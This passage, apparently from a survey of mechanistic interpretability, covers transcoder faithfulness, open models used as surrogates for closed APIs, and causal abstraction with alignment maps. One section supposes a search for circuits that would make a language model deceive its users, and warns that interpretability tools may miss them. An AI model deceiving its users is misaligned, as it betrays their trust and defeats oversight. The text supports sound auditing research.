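A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure toward sparsity, it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, four first-layer features worked like a lookup table. Each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote the correct values directly to both layers. A person reading the transcoder's graph would conclude that the network finds the answer in one step. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered both steps.

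A replacement model can match the network's state after every layer and still use a different mechanism. Here, the match was perfect at both layers, but the replacement got the second layer's values from the wrong source.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why. When the answer is yes, the original network has three active neurons, while the lookup table needs only one active feature. The extra output weights add little to the penalty, because it depends on the combined size of all of a feature's output weights. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a combined size of √2, about 1.41, while two separate features, each writing to one layer, total 2. The researchers suggest penalizing the weights for each layer separately, which would remove this advantage. An early attempt by someone else on a larger model did little to change how active features were distributed across layers.

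In discussion of the work, a reader suggested looking for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder fails, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful but thought that mechanistic faithfulness requires more than passing it. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication.

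A simple one-step lookup table supports the researcher's point. It has four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs, and adds their activations to get i. Like the trained transcoder, it is right on all 16 original inputs, though the transcoder's exact weights may differ. The accompanying table compares this one-step version with the two-step network.

| Test | Two-step network | One-step version |
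|---|---|---|
| Original input: a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| New input: a = 1, b = −1, c = 0.75, d = −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger input: a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 0, d = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original input, with e, f, g and h set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original and the one-step version agree on every input between −1 and 1, so testing more values in that range cannot distinguish them. Larger inputs can, but only if they are included in the test. Intervening on the connection between the layers can reveal the difference even for an input within the range. Setting the first layer's outputs to zero removes the information that the original's second layer needs, but the one-step version still computes its answer from a, b, c and d.

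It is less certain whether the same thing happens in large language models. When the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. Zhuo and colleagues partly confirm this pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their cross-layer transcoder used more features in the early layers than the difficulty of reconstructing them seemed to require, but it used the most in the middle layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct.

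The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same behavior. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, can complete a passage from a common software license with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the passage. The per-layer graph also included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. This suggests that the model uses general knowledge of verbs here and that the cross-layer graph missed it. But nobody knows the model's full mechanism, so the per-layer graph may also contain errors.

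### Which features belong to the original

Another way to look for features that the transcoder has invented is to train it again from a different random starting point. A feature that reflects something in the original network should usually reappear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the features that reappeared were mostly copies of single neurons. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, around 8,100 closely matched a neuron in the original MLP. About 94% of these reappeared in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the other features. The features that matched neurons also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's.

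Shabalin and Piotrowski used the MLP's own neurons as a replacement model. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, set the rest to zero and trained a simple linear correction for the output. This model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behavior. The result also challenges the main reason for using transcoders, which is that individual neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons can describe a circuit as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders.

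Transcoders still have advantages. When the researchers looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, they found suitable transcoder features for 75.6% of the phrases and suitable neurons for almost none. A feature that doesn't reappear in a second run may still usefully describe the network's activity, since there can be several good ways to divide that activity into parts. But it would be risky to treat it as part of the original mechanism without testing it by intervention.

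Changing the training loss can also make the parts of a replacement model fit the original better. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how training a language model to reason at length changes its MLPs. They kept the MLPs from before this training and added a small transcoder to each one to imitate the change. Besides the usual penalties for errors and active features, they used a bridging loss:

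1. Run the replacement model up to some layer, then pass its activations through the remaining layers of the reasoning model.
2. Do the reverse, starting with the reasoning model and finishing with the replacement.
3. Penalize any difference between the resulting predictions and the reasoning model's own, and add up the penalties for every layer at which the models could be joined.

This loss is more likely to expose an error in an early layer, because later layers of the replacement can't always compensate for it. With about ten active features per token at each layer, the replacement's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the model before reasoning training. Replacing fewer layers always gave a closer match, which suggests that each transcoder was imitating its own layer and not correcting earlier ones' mistakes.

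The bridging loss would probably not have prevented the errors in the two toy models. The memorizing feature and the lookup table both reproduce the correct activations on their training data, so joining them to the original network at any layer would leave its predictions unchanged. Hu and colleagues also tested some of their features on the reasoning model itself. Suppressing features linked to hesitation words such as "wait" made its responses shorter and only slightly less accurate. This is stronger evidence that the features reflect something in the reasoning model than a match between its outputs and the replacement model's would be.

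### When a mechanism is missing from the replacement

Suppose researchers search a replacement model for circuits that would make a language model deceive its users, and find none. Barez and colleagues warn that the original model may still have such circuits. The replacement may produce the same outputs in another way, so the researchers can conclude only that they didn't find the circuits in the replacement.

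In the lookup table example, ablating the second-layer neuron in the original network would remove the network's answer entirely. But the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in that layer, so a researcher could easily have wrongly concluded that the layer did nothing.

A mechanism can be absent from an attribution graph for several other reasons. It may be in the error nodes, as with the scrambled request for malware, or in the attention patterns that the graph takes as given. The graph also shows only active features, but a model's behavior may depend on what keeps a feature inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to look at features that don't appear in the graph by default.

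A replacement can also contain a mechanism that the original lacks. The absolute-value transcoder, for example, had a feature for recognizing p, but the network did not. Researchers can test for such a mechanism by intervening on the original, because they know what to look for. They have no such starting point when the replacement is missing a mechanism.

Barez and colleagues suggest checking replacement models with interchange interventions, like those used on the small XOR networks, and using the same comparison as a training goal. They also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how much the mechanisms can differ at a given reconstruction error. In the toy models, the lookup table had zero reconstruction error on the training data, so that error alone can't provide the limit.

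Until better guarantees exist, researchers who want to claim that a mechanism is absent need to know how often their method would miss it. They could estimate this by building the mechanism into test models, training replacements for those models and counting how often the mechanism appears in the resulting graphs. The estimate would apply only to mechanisms similar to those they built in.

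## An open language model used to explain a closed one

Researchers can check a replacement model against the original network because they have the original. Most people lack such access to the most widely used language models, because developers keep the internals private and offer the models through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text. Outsiders therefore often study an open, downloadable model and hope that their findings also hold for the closed one. The open model is then a surrogate for the closed target, but unlike a transcoder, it has not been trained to imitate the target's layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model's mechanism applies to another.

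In a typical example, *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses the open model Qwen-8B to work out which words in a question mattered to an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. The method hides some of the words and measures how much this lowers the probability Qwen-8B assigns to GPT-4o-mini's answer. On 50 questions, the chosen words matched a person's choices better than those from an earlier method that queried GPT-4o-mini itself (0.51 against 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). This shows that the method picks sensible words, but not that GPT-4o-mini relied on them. To show that, Picov and Goru would have had to remove the words from GPT-4o-mini's input and compare the effects.

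Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, made this kind of comparison for eleven models.

### What an API can reveal

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Let z be the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, and let u_t be the list of weights it uses to score token t. The token's logit is z · u_t, which means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Its log-probability is:

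log P(t) = z · u_t − C

C depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so a user who sees only a few tokens can't calculate it. But C is the same for all tokens and cancels when the user subtracts one log-probability from another. For a true-or-false question, this gives the log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false)

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the log-odds ℓ are log 3, or about 1.1. They therefore measure the closed model's internal state, but only along one direction.

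Users can also delete part of the input and query the model again. The deletion effect of segment i is the log-odds ℓ for the full input minus ℓ without that segment. If the log-odds are 3 with a sentence and 1 without it, the sentence has a deletion effect of 2.

Chlenski and colleagues compared a surrogate model S with a target model T using squared correlations. A score of 1 means that the two models' values have an exact linear relationship, and 0 means that they have none. In the table, Δℓ is the deletion effect and α is a model's attention to each segment.

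| Agreement on | Squared correlation between | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | ℓ_S and ℓ_T | The surrogate predicts how strongly the target favors each answer |
| Deletion effects | Δℓ_S and Δℓ_T | The same parts of the input matter to both models |
| Internal signals | α_S and α_T | Both models attend to the same parts of the input |
| Signals and effects | α_S and Δℓ_T | The surrogate's attention shows what matters to the target |

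Each claim holds only for the kinds of questions and deletions tested. None of these scores can support a claim about mechanism, because two models can depend on the same sentence but process it differently.

The eleven models were four Qwen models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran five of them on their own hardware and used APIs for the other six, including three large Llama models whose weights are public. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question.

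### How much of the match is agreement on the answer

Across the 55 pairs of models, median agreement was 0.718 on outputs and 0.451 on deletion effects, and output agreement was higher in every pair. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on deletion effects fell to 0.168. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often give the same answer for different reasons.

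The first two figures are hard to compare, however, because output agreement can be high for a trivial reason. Suppose two models get every question right. When the answer is true, each gives log-odds of 4 or 6 at random, and when it is false, −4 or −6. Within either group, one model's log-odds don't help predict the other's, so the squared correlation is 0. With the groups combined, it is 0.92, only because both models have positive log-odds on the same questions.

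Much of the agreement in the real data is of this kind. For Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, output agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 when the correct answer was true and 0.35 when it was false. The medians for all pairs show the same pattern:

| Questions | Outputs | Deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
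| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are correct, agreement is instead higher on deletion effects than on log-odds in all but two or three pairs. A deletion effect is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the general gap between true and false questions cancels out. The reversal shows that the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is a poor measure of how much models disagree about reasons. It doesn't prove that models agree more on reasons than on answers, because selecting only correct answers restricts the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

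Counting matching answers causes a similar problem. Two models that are each right on 90% of true-or-false questions will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) therefore proposes a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Output agreement is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that agreed more on outputs nearly always agreed more on deletion effects (rank correlation 0.94).

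The score of 0.451 also needs a baseline. Deleting the question makes most models less sure of their answer, so two models can agree on that effect without responding to the passage in the same way. The researchers shuffled one model's deletion effects among segments with the same role and position, for questions on which each model gave the same answer. Agreement fell to 0.175. For passage sentences alone, it fell from 0.404 to 0.017, which is better evidence that the models use some of the same information. Random variation between runs can't explain the remaining disagreement, because scores of at least 0.913 would still have been possible with that variation.

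Two models may respond similarly to one intervention but differently to another. In a separate test, the models had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage, and the researchers rewrote the instructions instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an output agreement of 0.84 under the new instructions, but their agreement on how those instructions changed the log-odds averaged only 0.095. One model can therefore be a poor predictor of how another responds to an intervention, even when the same company made both.

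### Similar attention, different effects

Attention patterns were much more similar across models than deletion effects were. Among the five models whose internals the researchers could examine, median agreement on attention was 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose outputs matched the others' poorly, attended to the same segments. But one model's attention barely predicted another's deletion effects, with a median score of 0.002.

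This last comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push a model toward either answer. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effect, the score rose to 0.199, or 0.136 for passage sentences alone. Attention therefore gives a little information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it supports.

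*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that attention patterns are more similar across models than the influence of each token is. Over 16 models, one model's attention had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of the others, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 for three estimates of influence. These scores are on a different scale from the squared correlations.

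Models can also respond to a deletion by similar amounts internally and still change their answers differently. If a deletion changes the internal state by Δz, and v is the direction u_true − u_false, then:

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

Suppose v has length 1 and deleting a sentence moves each model's state by 10 units. If the movement is at right angles to v in one model and has a cosine of 0.4 with v in the other, the log-odds stay the same in the first model and change by 4 in the second. A researcher who compared only the sizes of the movements would find a perfect match. In the experiment, agreement was 0.843 on the size of the change but 0.201 on the cosine. Much of the agreement on size came from segments such as the instructions, whose deletion moves every model's state a long way. For passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599.

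*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives further reason not to rely on internal similarity. In tests of 16 models on 800 reasoning problems, pairs of models had more similar internal states when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity probably comes from the models' design rather than from training.

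Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to tell from one model's internal state whether its answer was correct. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little information that the models share. Removing the information it used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. This could mean that the models share information they don't use, but the effect could also be small because there was little shared information to remove.

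A finding about an open model's mechanism may carry over to a closed model in one respect and not in another. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token in small models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, but their positions varied more. It is therefore safer to claim that a closed model has such heads than that they are in a particular layer. For more complex behavior, even a claim that the closed model has the same mechanism can fail. For example, the circuits for choosing between two names differ between the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

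### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average score doesn't show which questions a surrogate works well on. Chlenski and colleagues looked for these questions using Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. For each BoolQ question, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage, which requires no access to GPT-4o.

On the one-third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer was also the one that most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. In the first group, picking a sentence at random would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. Some of Qwen's success therefore didn't require a language model. The pattern held for all six API models, and also when Llama 3.1-8B was the surrogate.

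Qwen's confidence could not replace this measure. The two models were no more likely to choose the same sentence when Qwen was more confident in its answer, because a confident answer may not depend on any single sentence.

The method worked best when the answer was true, since one sentence often states the fact in question. An answer of false may depend on what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that. The method also did poorly at explaining the target's mistakes. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models chose the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even on the questions where Qwen depended most on one sentence. This is a serious weakness for auditing a closed model, because auditors often most need to explain its mistakes.

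### Linear surrogates

A surrogate can also be far simpler than its target. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so people can read the weights directly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear models to the outputs of neural networks and measured how well they matched. If f is the network and g the linear surrogate, the linearity score is:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

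E is an average over the inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means that the surrogate copies the network exactly.

One network predicted people's medical insurance costs. Its linear surrogate scored 0.92 at predicting the network's outputs, which supports the claim that it can predict them on similar data. On the same scale, the network scored 0.87 at predicting the actual costs, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. The network beat the ordinary linear model by 0.09, so the 8% of variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate missed could contain most of what made the network better.

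The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model, which is more surprising. If the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every kind of person, the best linear copy of the network would also have been the best linear model of the costs. So the surrogate must have copied some of the network's errors or fitted the network imperfectly. Either way, someone who wants to know what drives insurance costs would do better to fit a linear model directly to the costs.

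Eshbaugh also trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10% (about 0.65 in both). But the surrogate predicted the real values less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top 10%, because the network's accuracy had dropped sharply there. A stable match between a surrogate and a model therefore doesn't show that the model is still accurate.

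### Longer answers and newer models

On four-choice reading comprehension, agreement was again higher on outputs (0.791) than on deletion effects (0.334), though these scores use a multi-answer version of the measure and aren't directly comparable with those for BoolQ. Chlenski and colleagues tested only questions with a short list of possible answers, but most people use language models to write longer text, where no single pair of tokens represents the answer. A similar problem arises when a model reasons at length before answering, because its first token is no longer the answer.

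The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list. The researchers excluded these cases. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed about a quarter of the segments, including those on which the model was most confident.

The closed models in the study are now well behind the newest ones, and repeating the test on current models would be difficult because several don't provide log-probabilities. Google added them to one of its Gemini services in July 2025, and Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why newer models had stopped returning them, and a reply confirmed that the change was intentional. OpenAI's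 *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities as unsupported, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that its interface ignores requests for them. The study left out the GPT-5 family for lack of log-probabilities, although users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report getting some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

Without log-probabilities, an outsider can ask the same question many times and count the answers. But a model with log-odds of 7 for "true" answers "false" only about once in 1,100 tries, and some of GPT-4.1's log-odds were above 30, or less than once in ten trillion tries. For such questions, an outsider can see whether deleting a sentence reverses the answer, but not whether it makes the model slightly less sure.

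## Causal abstraction and the choice of map

Two models can agree on outputs, deletion effects and attention without working by the same steps. Causal abstraction formally defines what "the same steps" means when one model is much simpler than the other. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for interpretability, where the simpler model is usually a short algorithm and the other is a neural network.

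The comparison needs an alignment map, a function that matches internal states of the network to variables of the algorithm. The choice of map matters because a flexible enough map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. An algorithm can be treated as a causal model whose variables are its steps, and a neural network as one whose variables are its neurons. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the later rules then run as usual.

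Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. Comparing them takes two translations. The first, τ, turns a state of L into a state of H. The second, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the basic requirement in 2017. In the version given by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the following must hold for every intervention i that ω covers:

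τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, then runs the algorithm. The algorithm H abstracts the network L if both routes always give the same result. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two models must also agree without any changes.

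In 2019, Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. It divides the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and each group has its own function that computes the variable's value from those neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the definition also allows one more group for neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

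Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network built by hand. Its input is two pairs of items, with each item coded 0 or 1, and it outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network, two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Both are zero only if the first pair matches, so together they represent the algorithm's first variable. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. The four neurons in the next layer don't correspond to any variable and go into the leftover group.

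Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so approximate abstraction measures how far apart the two sides are, either in the worst case or on average over a set of interventions. The two measures can differ a lot. If an algorithm is wrong about every intervention involving one rare value but right about all others, and that value appears in 2% of the tests, the average agreement is still 98%.

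A researcher could remove the remaining errors by writing the exceptions into the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler, inexact algorithm may explain more. If a network treats two different items as the same and gives the wrong answer, the simple algorithm lets us say that the network misrepresented them. An algorithm that includes the exception would describe the same event as correct operation.

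### Interchange interventions

Suppose two algorithms both add three numbers, a, b and c. The first calculates a + b and then adds c. The second calculates b + c and then adds a. On the input (1, 2, 3), both give 6.

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. It runs a model on one input, called the base, but replaces an intermediate value with the value it takes on another input, called the source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7):

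- In the first algorithm, a + b is 9 on the source. Adding the base's c gives 9 + 3 = 12.
- In the second, b + c is 12 on the source. Adding the base's a gives 1 + 12 = 13.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher copies some of its internal activity from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports the first algorithm, and 13 supports the second. But if the source input is (4, 5, 6), both algorithms give 12, so the intervention can't distinguish them.

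The researcher also has to know which activity to copy. Suppose the network stores its intermediate values in two neurons, m = 0.8s − 0.6c and n = 0.6s + 0.8c, where s = a + b. Its output is 0.2m + 1.4n, which always equals s + c. On the base input, m is 0.6 and n is 4.2. On the source input, they are 3 and 11. Copying m alone gives an output of 6.48 and copying n alone gives 15.52, but neither algorithm predicts either number.

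The network does calculate a + b, but it spreads the result over both neurons. To find it, the researcher can describe the pair of neurons by two new coordinates:

- s = 0.8m + 0.6n
- c = 0.8n − 0.6m

This is a rotation of the original axes. In the new coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 7). Replacing only the first coordinate gives (9, 3). In the original coordinates, this is m = 5.4 and n = 7.8, and the output is 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

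### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other colleagues introduced, finds them by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the new coordinates will represent each of the algorithm's variables. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activity in each, h_b and h_s.
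2. Translate both into the new coordinates with the alignment map φ.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), and translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Run the rest of the network from this new state.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and adjust φ to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's output.

Training changes only the map, not the network's weights. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new base-source pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

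The original method limited φ to rotations. In a network trained on the task with two pairs of items, Geiger and other colleagues could not find groups of neurons that represented the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal the variables.

This test is more demanding than comparing outputs, because the network must respond correctly to changes in its internal state. However, the map is trained and tested on the same kind of intervention, so a high score is stronger evidence about new input pairs for the same swap than about other kinds of intervention.

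### Coordinates that the map leaves unused

A map often assigns only some of a layer's coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The definition allows the rest to affect the output, because it covers only interventions on the groups that represent variables. A standard interchange intervention leaves the unassigned coordinates at their base values, so whatever they contribute to the output stays in place.

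In the adding network, the algorithm's only intermediate variable is a + b, so the map uses only the first coordinate. But the second coordinate holds c, and replacing it with the source's value changes the output on the base from 6 to 10. Similarly, in the network that compares two pairs, the four leftover neurons carry everything from the first layer to the output, and setting them all to zero would make the network answer yes every time.

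To support the omission claim, a researcher must also vary the unused coordinates, for example by taking their values from a third input, as causal scrubbing does. This is one reason causal scrubbing can disagree with an interchange test. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method it compares accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

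### A map that can align anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits φ to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set (one that could be listed). This is true of text, since every text is a finite string of tokens.
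- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm would take on real inputs, as researchers' interventions normally do. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if their activity has unlimited precision.

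The proof constructs a map that itself computes what the algorithm would output. The map recodes the layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Swapping a coordinate then gives a combination that no ordinary input produces, in which one coordinate identifies the source input and the rest identify the base input. These two inputs determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, so the map can translate the combination back into a network state that leads to that output. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists, and there are enough such states for every combination to have its own.

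With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, a researcher can define the map so that the swap gives 12 if they favor the first adding algorithm, or 13 if they favor the second. The network only has to turn the chosen state into an output. Like the trained decoder in the digital sphinx, the map supplies the ability that the researcher then attributes to the network.

However, even the most flexible map can't align a layer with an algorithm if the layer has lost information that the algorithm needs. The adding network with neurons m and n stores only a + b and c, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activity. If a researcher replaces the value of b + c with 12, the second algorithm gives 13 for the first input and 14 for the second. Because the network is in the same state for both inputs, no map can produce both results.

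Geiger and colleagues describe a smaller case in which a circuit appears to follow an algorithm because of the map chosen. A circuit for the task with two pairs calculates the whole answer in one step, D_2, and copies it to the output. It also calculates whether the first pair matches, D_1, but never uses the result. Under a suitable map, this circuit counts as following the two-step algorithm. The map treats agreement between D_1 and D_2 as meaning that the second pair matches. To change the first pair's result while keeping the second's, the experimenter must therefore reverse both D_1 and D_2. The answer changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because the experimenter changed D_2 directly.

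### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can learn much more complicated maps.

They first repeated the task with two pairs of items. Each item was a vector of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results were available only in earlier layers. With the flexible map, the score was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for some untrained networks with random weights, where random guessing would score about 50%.

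They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. Swapping this variable's value should make the model choose the other name. With the flexible map, the swap had this effect 100% of the time in untrained models of all sizes. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, but the map could align them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training.

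Using the same input as both base and source would have revealed the problem with these models without further training. The swap then changes nothing, whatever the map, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which will often be wrong if it can't do the task. Such a network therefore doesn't meet the definition of abstraction, which includes undisturbed runs, or the theorem's fifth condition. Because it still got a perfect score, interchange intervention accuracy can't be interpreted without the network's ordinary accuracy.

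This check doesn't help when the network can do the task and the question is which algorithm it uses. Sutter and colleagues studied this case with networks they trained to use a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of items, and p, q and r stand for whether each pair matches. The answer is yes if p and q are both true or if q and r are both true. One algorithm first calculates "p and q" and "q and r", while the other first calculates "q" and "p or r" and reaches the same answer. The table gives approximate scores for the layer that the researchers trained to hold the intermediate results.

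| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | The same | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | The other | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| q, "p or r" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| q, "p or r" | The other | 65% | 100% |

Researchers could identify the right algorithm both times with the linear map, but could barely distinguish the two algorithms with the flexible one. This is more worrying than the scores from random networks because these networks could do the task, and researchers would normally want to know how.

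Failure to find a map is also hard to interpret. In one run, training made no visible progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded. A researcher who stopped early would have reported that the network didn't match the algorithm.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and their scores in the table identified the right algorithm. Their scores also tracked learning better than the flexible map's did. In the largest Pythia model, the flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, but linear maps came close to that only once the model had learned the task.

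The table's networks were an easy case for linear maps, because the researchers had trained them to keep each intermediate result in its own set of neurons. Using only linear maps is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but a linear map could miss a real mechanism in a network that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way, although they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable like this.

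Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, starts from a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. In a language model that handles English correctly, one direction in its activity, v, might control the verb, which is plural if v is above 0 and singular if below. Another direction, g, might record gender but have no effect on the verb.

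Suppose all the test sentences have singular subjects, so v is always −1, while g is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which (apart from scale) gives two new coordinates, v + g and v − g:

| Sentence | v + g | v − g | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Base with v + g from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

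After the swap, v is 1 and the verb becomes plural. The connection between g and v exists only in the researcher's coordinates, but it makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions.

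Experiments on two language models confirmed that this happens in practice, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the map made gender control the verb. This example is harmless because nobody would believe that gender controls the verb, and checking the model's ordinary answers would rule it out.

The second, more serious example is Llama 3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A published benchmark suggests that it might store whether to carry a one. If it does, swapping in that variable from a sum with no carry should change the tens digit of a sum that has one. For example, copying it from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

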